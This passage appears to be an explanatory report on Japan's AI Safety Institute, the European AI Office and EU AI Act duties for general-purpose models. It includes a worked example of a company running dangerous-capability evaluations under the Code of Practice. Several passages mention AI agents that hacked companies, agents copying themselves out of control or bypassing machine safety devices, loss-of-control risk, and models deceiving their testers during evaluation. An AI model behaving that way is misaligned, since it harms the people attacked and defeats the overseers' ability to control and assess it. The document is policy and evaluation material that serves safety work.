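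The evaluation guide describes two common ways for software to judge a chatbot's answers. A simple program can search for forbidden words or phrases, or a second LLM can judge the answers. With either method, a company can ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and repeat them after every update, which would be slow and expensive by hand.

A word list will miss a dangerous answer in unexpected wording, and it may flag a harmless safety warning. An LLM handles rewording better but also makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its judgements. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, software can hardly cover every perspective, and companies should combine tools with other methods. For example, no set of questions can show whether the hospital's staff would respond to an alarm at night. Good results also apply only to the questions tested, and real patients will ask others.

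### From general guides to particular industries

J-AISI adapts its general advice to particular fields through its working group of companies. J-AISI's July 2026 overview lists four subgroups, which cover health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment. The last two topics matter in every industry.

The healthcare subgroup has written its own version of the evaluation guide. The Japan AI Safety Institute's announcement, *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイドの公開*, describes a guide for companies with few specialists. The guide explains what to evaluate in each of five phases of an AI system's life and gives ten perspectives, with the risks to expect under each. Part of it is available as a file that companies can load into an AI service, and a companion document contains sample prompts and instructions for agents. A company could therefore use one AI system to do much of the evaluation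 of another, which would save time but require the same human checks as any LLM judge.

The overview does not list a separate publication by the robotics subgroup, but the evaluation guide's new section on agents covers some of the same topics. According to that section, a company whose agent controls a machine should make sure that the agent cannot bypass the machine's safety devices.

In March 2025, J-AISI published a guidebook on managing data quality for AI. Unusually for a Japanese agency, it made the English text the official version and produced only a summary in Japanese, according to its August 2025 overview.

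Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. This is harder for AI because the software changes after the customer buys it, so a system that was safe when certified may not be safe after later updates. J-AISI is working on "joint certification", which would assess the product together with how the company manages it. J-AISI is considering this approach alongside the work of international standards bodies, which are developing a framework for assessing AI products.

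J-AISI surveyed which ministries and organisations were working on which technical problems so that it could decide what to write next. In February 2025 it published the results as a discussion paper, the Activity Map on AI Safety, which is meant to reveal neglected subjects and connections between projects. The July 2026 overview places J-AISI's guides on the map, including newer ones on responding to AI incidents and on the chief AI officer's job. Hiramoto cited a survey in which about 40% of Japanese companies had such an officer, although the job had no clear definition.

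### The crosswalk with the NIST framework

J-AISI compared the AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a two-part "crosswalk". According to the institute's slides, the first part, from April, matches the terms in the two documents, and the second, from September, matches their contents.

NIST's framework was a useful one to compare with because other governments and standards bodies had already compared their own documents with it. A company that knows the Japanese guidelines can look up the matching passage in NIST's framework and go from there to Singapore's testing framework or an international standard. J-AISI also translated NIST's framework into Japanese and checked the translation with the US Commerce and State Departments, according to its 2025 report.

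The crosswalk shows that two documents cover the same subject. They may still set different expectations for a company, so following one doesn't prove that the company has followed the other. The crosswalk can help a company that sells in both countries avoid starting again, but it gives no legal protection in either.

### How widely companies use the guides

J-AISI's overviews of August 2025 and July 2026 list its guides but not how many companies use them, though there is some indirect evidence of use. The healthcare subgroup based its guide on the general one, and in June 2026 the Japan Digital Health Alliance (2026), an industry body, presented the subgroup's work to others in the field. J-AISI also reported that the financial industry has based its own AI guidelines on the AI Guidelines for Business.

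This shows that organised industries read the government's guidance and adapt it. It is weak evidence that companies test their systems, because a company can copy a guide into its internal rules without ever running test attacks on its chatbot. Hiramoto raised a similar concern when he warned companies against writing in-house guidelines from J-AISI's material and then feeling safe. He wanted them to keep updating those guidelines.

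### Testing applications and testing models

J-AISI's guides mainly help companies find out whether a particular AI system is safe to use, while the British and American institutes put much of their effort into finding out whether a capable attacker could use a model to do something dangerous.

Under J-AISI's guide, the tester asks for information that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and checks that the system refuses or leaves it out. A refusal does not show whether the model could provide that information. To find out, the tester needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards and an expert to judge the answers, and most companies that buy a model have neither.

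The guide does include tests of the LLM before a company builds it into a product, but these use the same perspectives and mostly examine whether the LLM's output is acceptable. J-AISI takes a similar approach to agents. It lists the risk that an agent might copy itself out of control, and suggests checks such as counting the agents that are running and tracking how much computing power they use. These are sensible precautions for a company's own system, but they don't measure whether the model can copy itself to someone else's computers.

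Tests of an application can therefore miss a danger in the underlying model. Even if the Osaka hospital's tests correctly showed that its chatbot refused every question about hacking, a criminal could still get help with hacking from the same model through another service with weaker protection.

Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities would miss most of the hospital's problems. UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would not have revealed the old leaflet or the open appointments folder, because neither was part of the model. A model too weak to hack anything could still have told a patient to fast for six hours. The hospital is best placed to find such faults because it knows its documents and patients, and no national institute could test every chatbot in the country.

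### Has J-AISI published tests of advanced models?

J-AISI's July 2026 overview describes guides, the activity map, annual reports and work with other countries, but it does not list an evaluation of any named advanced model. The overview is a summary and may leave out smaller publications, but it would probably include a test of a leading model. In April, the Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and money to carry out evaluations by itself, which also suggests that it has not done such a test.

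J-AISI has some practical experience. It attacked a RAG system for its red-teaming guide, though it did so to show companies the method. It has also taken part in multilingual tests with other countries. In November 2024, researchers from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, two universities and the Japan Deep Learning Association evaluated LLMs at a red-teaming event in Singapore.

J-AISI has published no results on closed models, possibly because developers often give institutes access in confidence. It has also published none on open-weight models, where confidentiality would not be the reason. J-AISI could test these models, as CAISI has done, once it has enough evaluators.

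## The decision that created the European AI Office

On 24 January 2024, the Commission adopted the decision that created the European AI Office. The decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 February, the day J-AISI opened, and took effect on 21 February. Some sources date the Office to June 2024 because it was due to begin work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

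The European Commission created the Office before the law it was meant to enforce existed, because it wanted people in place to prepare for that law. The European Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, but the Act entered into force only in August 2024. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) therefore refers throughout to a "forthcoming Regulation".

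### Inside DG CONNECT

Article 1 makes the Office part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The Office works under that department's annual plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Despite its name, it does not have the separate status that the EU's financial rules give some other Commission offices. Its single chain of command is simpler than the Japanese arrangement, in which J-AISI reports to a council of ministries.

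Under Article 8, the Commission planned to staff and fund the Office mainly by moving existing people and money. The Office's officials were to come from within DG CONNECT, "in the light of budgetary constraints". The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for other staff and operating costs.

### Evaluation, enforcement and promotion

The Office's first task under Article 3 is to develop "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating what general-purpose models can do, especially very large models with systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to the most capable models). J-AISI received a similar task in the same month. Under Article 5, the Office works on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of specialists within the Commission.

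The Office also monitors how companies apply the rules for general-purpose models. It watches for unforeseen risks, partly by responding to alerts from a panel of scientists. If it suspects a breach, it can investigate by collecting complaints and evaluating the model, and it helps the Commission prepare a decision. J-AISI does no comparable monitoring or enforcement work.

The rest of Article 3 is mostly administrative. The Office helps draft guidance and requests for technical standards, and it encourages companies to draw up codes of practice. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

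The Office must also promote AI. Article 2 requires it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that make the EU more competitive and help its economy grow. It must work with startups and help other Commission departments use AI in their fields. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office's official web page, describes a strategy to get more small businesses to use AI and a programme called GenAI4EU, which encourages new applications in 14 industrial sectors and in government.

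Under Article 7, the Office helps the Commission cooperate with other countries on AI, helps carry out international agreements and promotes "the Union approach to trustworthy AI". In practice, this means explaining and defending European regulation abroad.

### Who holds the powers

The AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which acts through the Office. Under the Act's definitions, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR also describes the Commission as "acting through" the Office in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

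Under the founding decision, Office staff conduct the evaluations and gather the evidence, but they assist "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". A fine against a large American developer would therefore come from the Commission, the EU's executive, and could have diplomatic consequences.

### Six units and about 145 people

The Office has six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The Law Society of Ireland and EUbusiness reported what the Commission expected of most of the units in 2024, but the health unit came later.

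| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | Identifying systemic risks in models and ways to reduce them |
| Regulation and Compliance | Contributing to investigations and sanctions under the AI Act |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Supporting and funding research and development |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Overseeing the EU's AI strategy, tracking investment and encouraging businesses to use AI |
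| AI for Societal Good | International projects in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
| AI in Health and Life Science | AI in medicine and biology |

The safety unit evaluates models and has 36 to 38 people, depending on the source. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 on 28 July. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article drawing on Politico, reported 37. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the unit had 38 people, the compliance unit had 34 and the whole Office had 145.

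Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had "over 40" staff. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Staff turnover or different ways of counting could easily explain a gap of a few people. The Commission has not confirmed the figure of 36, but the difference between 36 and 38 matters little in practice.

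On any of these counts, the safety unit is larger than the whole of J-AISI and well under half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. Only about half of the Office's staff work in the two units that enforce the Act. The Office was also slow to reach its planned size. The Commission had expected it to start with more than 140 staff in June 2024, but a year later it had only "more than 100 experts", according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

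The Office may gain more staff in 2027. By July 2026, the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares explains. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) was therefore premature in reporting that month that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expected about 40 more positions in the two enforcement units during 2027. The Commission had already advertised contract jobs in those units.

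Even that may be too few staff. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, suggested that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. It attributed slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match what AI companies offer.

### Vacant posts at the top

Two of the most important jobs stayed empty for a long time. One was head of the safety unit, which had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the Office, ran it. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse for the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and had spent two decades on digital policy, including mobile roaming charges, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

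The Commission had also advertised for a Lead Scientific Adviser in late 2024, to lead the scientific side of the Office's work on general-purpose models. It eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, and announced this in August 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The job advertisement, which Euronews (2025) quoted, particularly emphasized "testing and evaluation" in close collaboration with the safety unit. The Office therefore wrote its guidance for developers, and helped produce the Code of Practice, without the scientist meant to oversee such work.

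It did better at hiring specialists for less senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Such people know how developers and other institutes test models, which is valuable in a small team.

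### Buying in expertise

The Office can use contractors for some of its testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A contractor can build a test that needs rare expertise, such as knowledge of how people make pathogens more dangerous. But Office staff need to understand the test well enough to defend its results if a company challenges them in court.

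ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports DG CONNECT. A different kind of outside testing will begin when the EU's rules take effect for high-risk AI systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as hiring. The Office will be responsible for pre-sale checks on some of the high-risk systems it supervises, and the Commission must give this work to notified bodies, which are independent testing organisations recognised by the EU. The company seeking approval will pay these bodies directly.

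### The Board, the Forum and the Panel

Three advisory bodies give the Office information and opinions from outside the Commission. None of them can order a company to do anything.

The AI Board represents the member states. It coordinates national authorities so that companies do not face 27 interpretations of the same rule, and it advises the Commission on policy. The Office serves as the Board's secretariat, so it helps prepare the meetings of a body that advises it. At the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, members compared their experience with sandboxes, banned uses of AI and market checks, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Ireland chaired the meeting as holder of the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The Board has since changed its rules and will elect a chair for a two-year term, which should give it more continuity.

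The Advisory Forum includes companies, startups, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. On 16 November its members elected Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, as co-chair for commercial interests, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, as co-chair for the other members.

After a summer in which AI agents hacked companies, Lázaro Cabrera had already warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She argued that it should cover the full range of risks, not just those in the headlines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and suggested cyber risks as one place to start. The Office has about 70 people in its enforcement units,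 too few to do both fully.

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair. The panel advises the Office and national authorities, and it can alert the Office to risks from general-purpose models. This could partly make up for the Office's lack of staff, because a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model has a formal route to the regulator. However, the experts do not replace full-time evaluators, and member states may have to pay for their help.

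Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, works for the Office and helps direct its science, while the panel's members advise it from outside.

### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law expanded the Office's responsibilities and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which was the focus of news coverage.

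The Commission already had exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gives the Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems, meaning the finished products that people use, such as chatbots. The first group consists of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The second consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one under the EU's Digital Services Act.

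ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a company in Lyon builds a tutoring service on the same model, a French authority supervises the service while the Commission supervises the model. If the service gives pupils dangerous advice, the two authorities may have to work out together whether the fault lies in the model or in how the company used it.

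National authorities also keep several kinds of system that would otherwise belong to the first group:

- AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices
- AI for running critical infrastructure
- certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice

These exceptions exist because specialist regulators already oversee such fields. National authorities also supervise most organisations that only use an AI system, even when the Office supervises its maker. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use.

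For the systems it supervises, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are safe. It can inspect business premises in the EU, impose fines, and order a company to give access to a system and explain how it works. Unlike the rules on models, the Omnibus assigns these powers to "the AI Office" by name, but the Office is still part of the Commission and not a separate agency.

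National authorities can ask the Office to act if they suspect a system under its supervision breaks the law. The Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers, and it must give reasons if it will not. It must also notify the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

All this adds a lot of work for an office that was already short of staff. The Omnibus says the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so this does not guarantee any money. Its preamble also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the jobs advertised in the summer were contract positions.

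### Whether a promoter of AI can regulate it

The Office has to help European companies build and sell AI while it polices the companies that make the most advanced models. The same commissioner oversees both jobs, and for about a year and a half one official led both the Office and its safety unit. An agency outside the Commission could have had its own director and budget, and would not have had to consider how its decisions affected the EU's industrial strategy.

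The pressure from outside the EU is probably greater. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington could also treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Officials who only assessed models could ignore this pressure, but the commissioners who decide on fines also have to think about trade and defence.

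Before enforcement began, worried researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose group helped organise the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and funding of enforcement.

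Virkkunen denies that the two aims conflict. She argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, so a body that makes AI safer also helps people adopt it. This is a reasonable defence of having rules, and it may well hold for European businesses deciding whether to buy an AI product. It answers the worry about trade less well, because a fine could increase European trust in AI and still provoke American retaliation.

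The Commission's record is a better argument. It has long enforced competition law while promoting European industry, and it fined Google despite the Trump administration's hostility to its digital rules. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. The record shows that the Commission is willing to penalise powerful companies, but neither it nor the treaties make the Office independent of the Commission's own political priorities.

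Companies that think the Office has treated them unfairly can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review its decisions and fines. This protects them from an overly aggressive regulator, but there is less protection against one that does too little. The Office's duty to answer national authorities within four months helps, though it covers AI systems and not the underlying models, where the most serious risks lie.

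### Whether a regulator is a safety institute

Governments often list the Office alongside the institutes in London, Washington and Tokyo, and the EU has belonged to their international network since the network was founded. The Commission mentions collaboration with "similar institutions worldwide" on its web page. The Office is also a regulator, so whether it is similar depends on whether an AI safety institute can be one too.

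*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European AI Office does not fit this description because it investigates companies, and the Commission can fine them based on its work.

The same study found that the three institutes all centred on safety evaluation and also worked on research, standards and international cooperation. The Office's tasks include all of these. Its founding decision puts evaluation methods first, and its safety unit has hired from UK AISI. The first three institutes all lacked legal powers, but that does not mean a body with such powers cannot do the same scientific work.

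When the Office uses its new powers over AI systems, it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. UK AISI, by contrast, can share findings with allied governments on terms it agrees with developers.

The safety unit resembles the other institutes more closely than the whole Office does. Its 38 or so people do similar work to their counterparts in London, while most of the other hundred or so write rules, fund research or encourage businesses to use AI. Counting all 145 as safety staff would overstate Europe's testing capacity about fourfold.

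The unit also cannot yet check companies' claims independently on a large scale. In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties still depended on what providers declared about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results of companies' own evaluations and how much computing power they use.

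## What EU law requires of general-purpose models, and where evaluation comes in

The AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose models to document them. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The amendments of July 2026 hardly changed these duties, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

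A model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb: a model probably counts if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. The rule has exceptions, such as models that can only transcribe speech, which are too narrow to count however much compute went into training them. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

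### What every provider must do

Under Article 53, every provider must:

- write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the results were, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining
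- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template

This tier is only loosely connected to safety evaluation. Article 53 requires a provider to record the tests it ran but does not prescribe any, so a provider that ran few tests would have little to record.

The information that model developers must give other companies is more useful to people who test finished products. J-AISI's guides are voluntary, so a Japanese hospital testing its chatbot depends on what the model's developer chooses to tell it or its supplier. In the EU, the chatbot's supplier is entitled to a description of what the model can and cannot do.

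Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the Office's questions. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so without this rule the Office would often have nobody in Europe to contact.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, so a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has many users. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk.

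### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists the four extra duties in Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including red teaming. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, from development to use. It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

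The second duty depends heavily on the first, because a provider can do little about a dangerous ability it has not found. But the article does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them, and the "standardised protocols" it mentions are still at an early stage. Lawmakers left these details to codes of practice and, eventually, to European technical standards.

### How a model enters the second tier

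A model belongs in the second tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The bar therefore rises as models improve. Testers could check a finished model against it, but regulators want to know about such models earlier, so Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is a hundred times the compute threshold for a general-purpose model.

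For many language models, a provider can estimate the figure with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

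Calanque, an invented company in Marseille, plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would need 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Calanque would have to train the smaller model on about 24 trillion tokens to reach it.

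The formula works for "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. Providers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. If Calanque used 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second, and ran them at half that speed, it would reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days.

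The Commission expects providers to count all compute that adds to the model's abilities. If Calanque has another model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

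Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model has met the compute threshold or will meet it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the guidelines tell them to estimate training compute before the main training run. Calanque would therefore have to notify the Commission before it had finished training its model.

Calanque could argue in its notification that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The company must prove this with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. It cannot rely on good safeguards, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. Calanque has to meet the second-tier duties while the Commission considers its case.

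The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, its abilities and how many businesses and people use it, so a model below the compute line could still end up in the second tier. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

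A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, which for Calanque's model would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Few companies use close to that much compute on a modification, so most businesses that adapt a model for their own use do not fall into the second tier.

### Criticism of the compute threshold

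The experts who drafted the safety rules in the Code of Practice expect the 10^25 FLOP threshold to cover too many models. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Only a handful of models were above the threshold when the Act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would be within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, and explore measures based on what a model can do.

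The threshold can also miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can gain many of the larger model's abilities and still fall below the threshold. Training compute also does not reflect capabilities that a model may gain after release from better tools or more time to work on each answer.

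The Commission accepts part of this criticism. In explaining its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It still considers compute the most suitable measure for now, because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission has promised to keep looking for alternatives and may use benchmarks in future.

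For the second tier, the Act also partly corrects each kind of error. Providers can contest the status of a weak model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a strong one below it. Both procedures depend on evidence of what the model can do, so they again require the evaluation that the compute threshold was meant to simplify. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, though it is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

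### One model's path through the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its ten commitments on safety and security apply only to models with systemic risk.

Suppose that Calanque signs the Code. The steps below are real, but the company's decisions and test results are invented.

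| Stage | Who does the work | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the training run | Calanque estimates the compute | A notification within two weeks |
| Safety framework | Calanque writes and approves it | The full text within five business days of approval |
| Evaluation | Calanque's testers and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The results later, in the Model Report |
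| Decision to release | Calanque's management | The reasons, in the Model Report |
| Release | Calanque | The Model Report by release day, or up to 15 business days later with permission |
| After release | Calanque and outside evaluators | Incident reports and updated Model Reports |

#### The safety framework

Calanque first writes a safety framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. It has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

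The most important part is a set of risk tiers. For each main risk, Calanque defines tiers of measurable ability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the protections it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. For cyberattacks, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template in which the unacceptable tier is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. Calanque can word its tier differently, and decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection if it can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in a quarter of its attempts.

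The framework also explains who is responsible for what. One way to satisfy the Code is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Calanque must review the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if an incident suggests it is inadequate.

#### The four named risks

Every signatory must analyse four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier to build or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
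- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could help attackers carry out large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding unknown software flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Calanque also has to look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests areas to start with, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. It gives much less detail about these than about the four risks that companies must assess, and companies have more freedom to decide that such a risk is not systemic. A company worried about costs might well concentrate on the required four.

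For each risk, Calanque writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

#### The company's own evaluations

Calanque's staff then test the model. They can use question sets, practical tasks, red teaming and "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some tests must be open-ended so that the team has a chance of finding unexpected abilities. During training, Calanque also runs lighter, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance.

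The Code sets three quality standards for the full evaluations. The result must be accurate for the test itself, so the team needs enough attempts and must make sure the model has not seen the answers in training. The result must also be a reasonable guide to what would happen outside the test. Finally, other researchers must be able to repeat the test and get a consistent result.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. At least one developer reported biological or chemical tests in which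 the model passed if any of five attempts succeeded.

In its first cyber test, Calanque's model fails all 20 attempts to break into the simulated network, mostly because it refuses. The team then tests a version without safeguards, giving it standard hacking software and more time, and it succeeds in four of 20 attempts. The second result better measures what a determined attacker could get from the model.

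#### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Independent evaluators must also assess the model, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Calanque must give them adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, data about its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. With this access, which ordinary customers don't get, the evaluators can repeat the second cyber test as well as the first.

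The Code defines independence strictly. An evaluator must not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. But Calanque chooses the evaluator, and only has to explain to the AI Office why that evaluator is qualified.

A provider can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already known to be safe enough. Calanque would have to show that its model scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and that no new danger is foreseeable. It would also need detailed knowledge of the older model, so it could normally use only its own models or ones whose parameters it has. It could compare its model with any that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even one that never went through the Code's full process, as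 long as there is no good reason to think the older model's risks unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a provider cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those that can may be busy with larger companies. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that this field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. A provider could therefore realistically need this exception, but it is also the easier of the two to abuse, because a company in a hurry could make a few late enquiries and call them reasonable efforts. If Calanque used either exception, it would have to justify doing so in its Model Report.

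#### Deciding whether to release the model

Calanque's management compares the results with the risk tiers. The model completed 20% of the attacks, which is below the 25% limit. But the Code requires a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model, safeguards can fail and abilities can improve after the assessment. With only 20 attempts, one more success would have brought the model to the limit. Calanque therefore treats the tier as reached.

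A signatory may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must add protections and repeat the assessment. Calanque decides to block most hacking requests and to offer the model's full cyber abilities only to customers it has checked. Its red team attacks the new safeguards, and management approves the release after a second assessment.

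The company also has to guard the model against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. It must plan for threats including a hostile group about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company does not need these measures if its model is weaker than one that anybody can already download.

The AI Office does not take part in the decision, and Calanque does not need its approval.

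#### The Model Report

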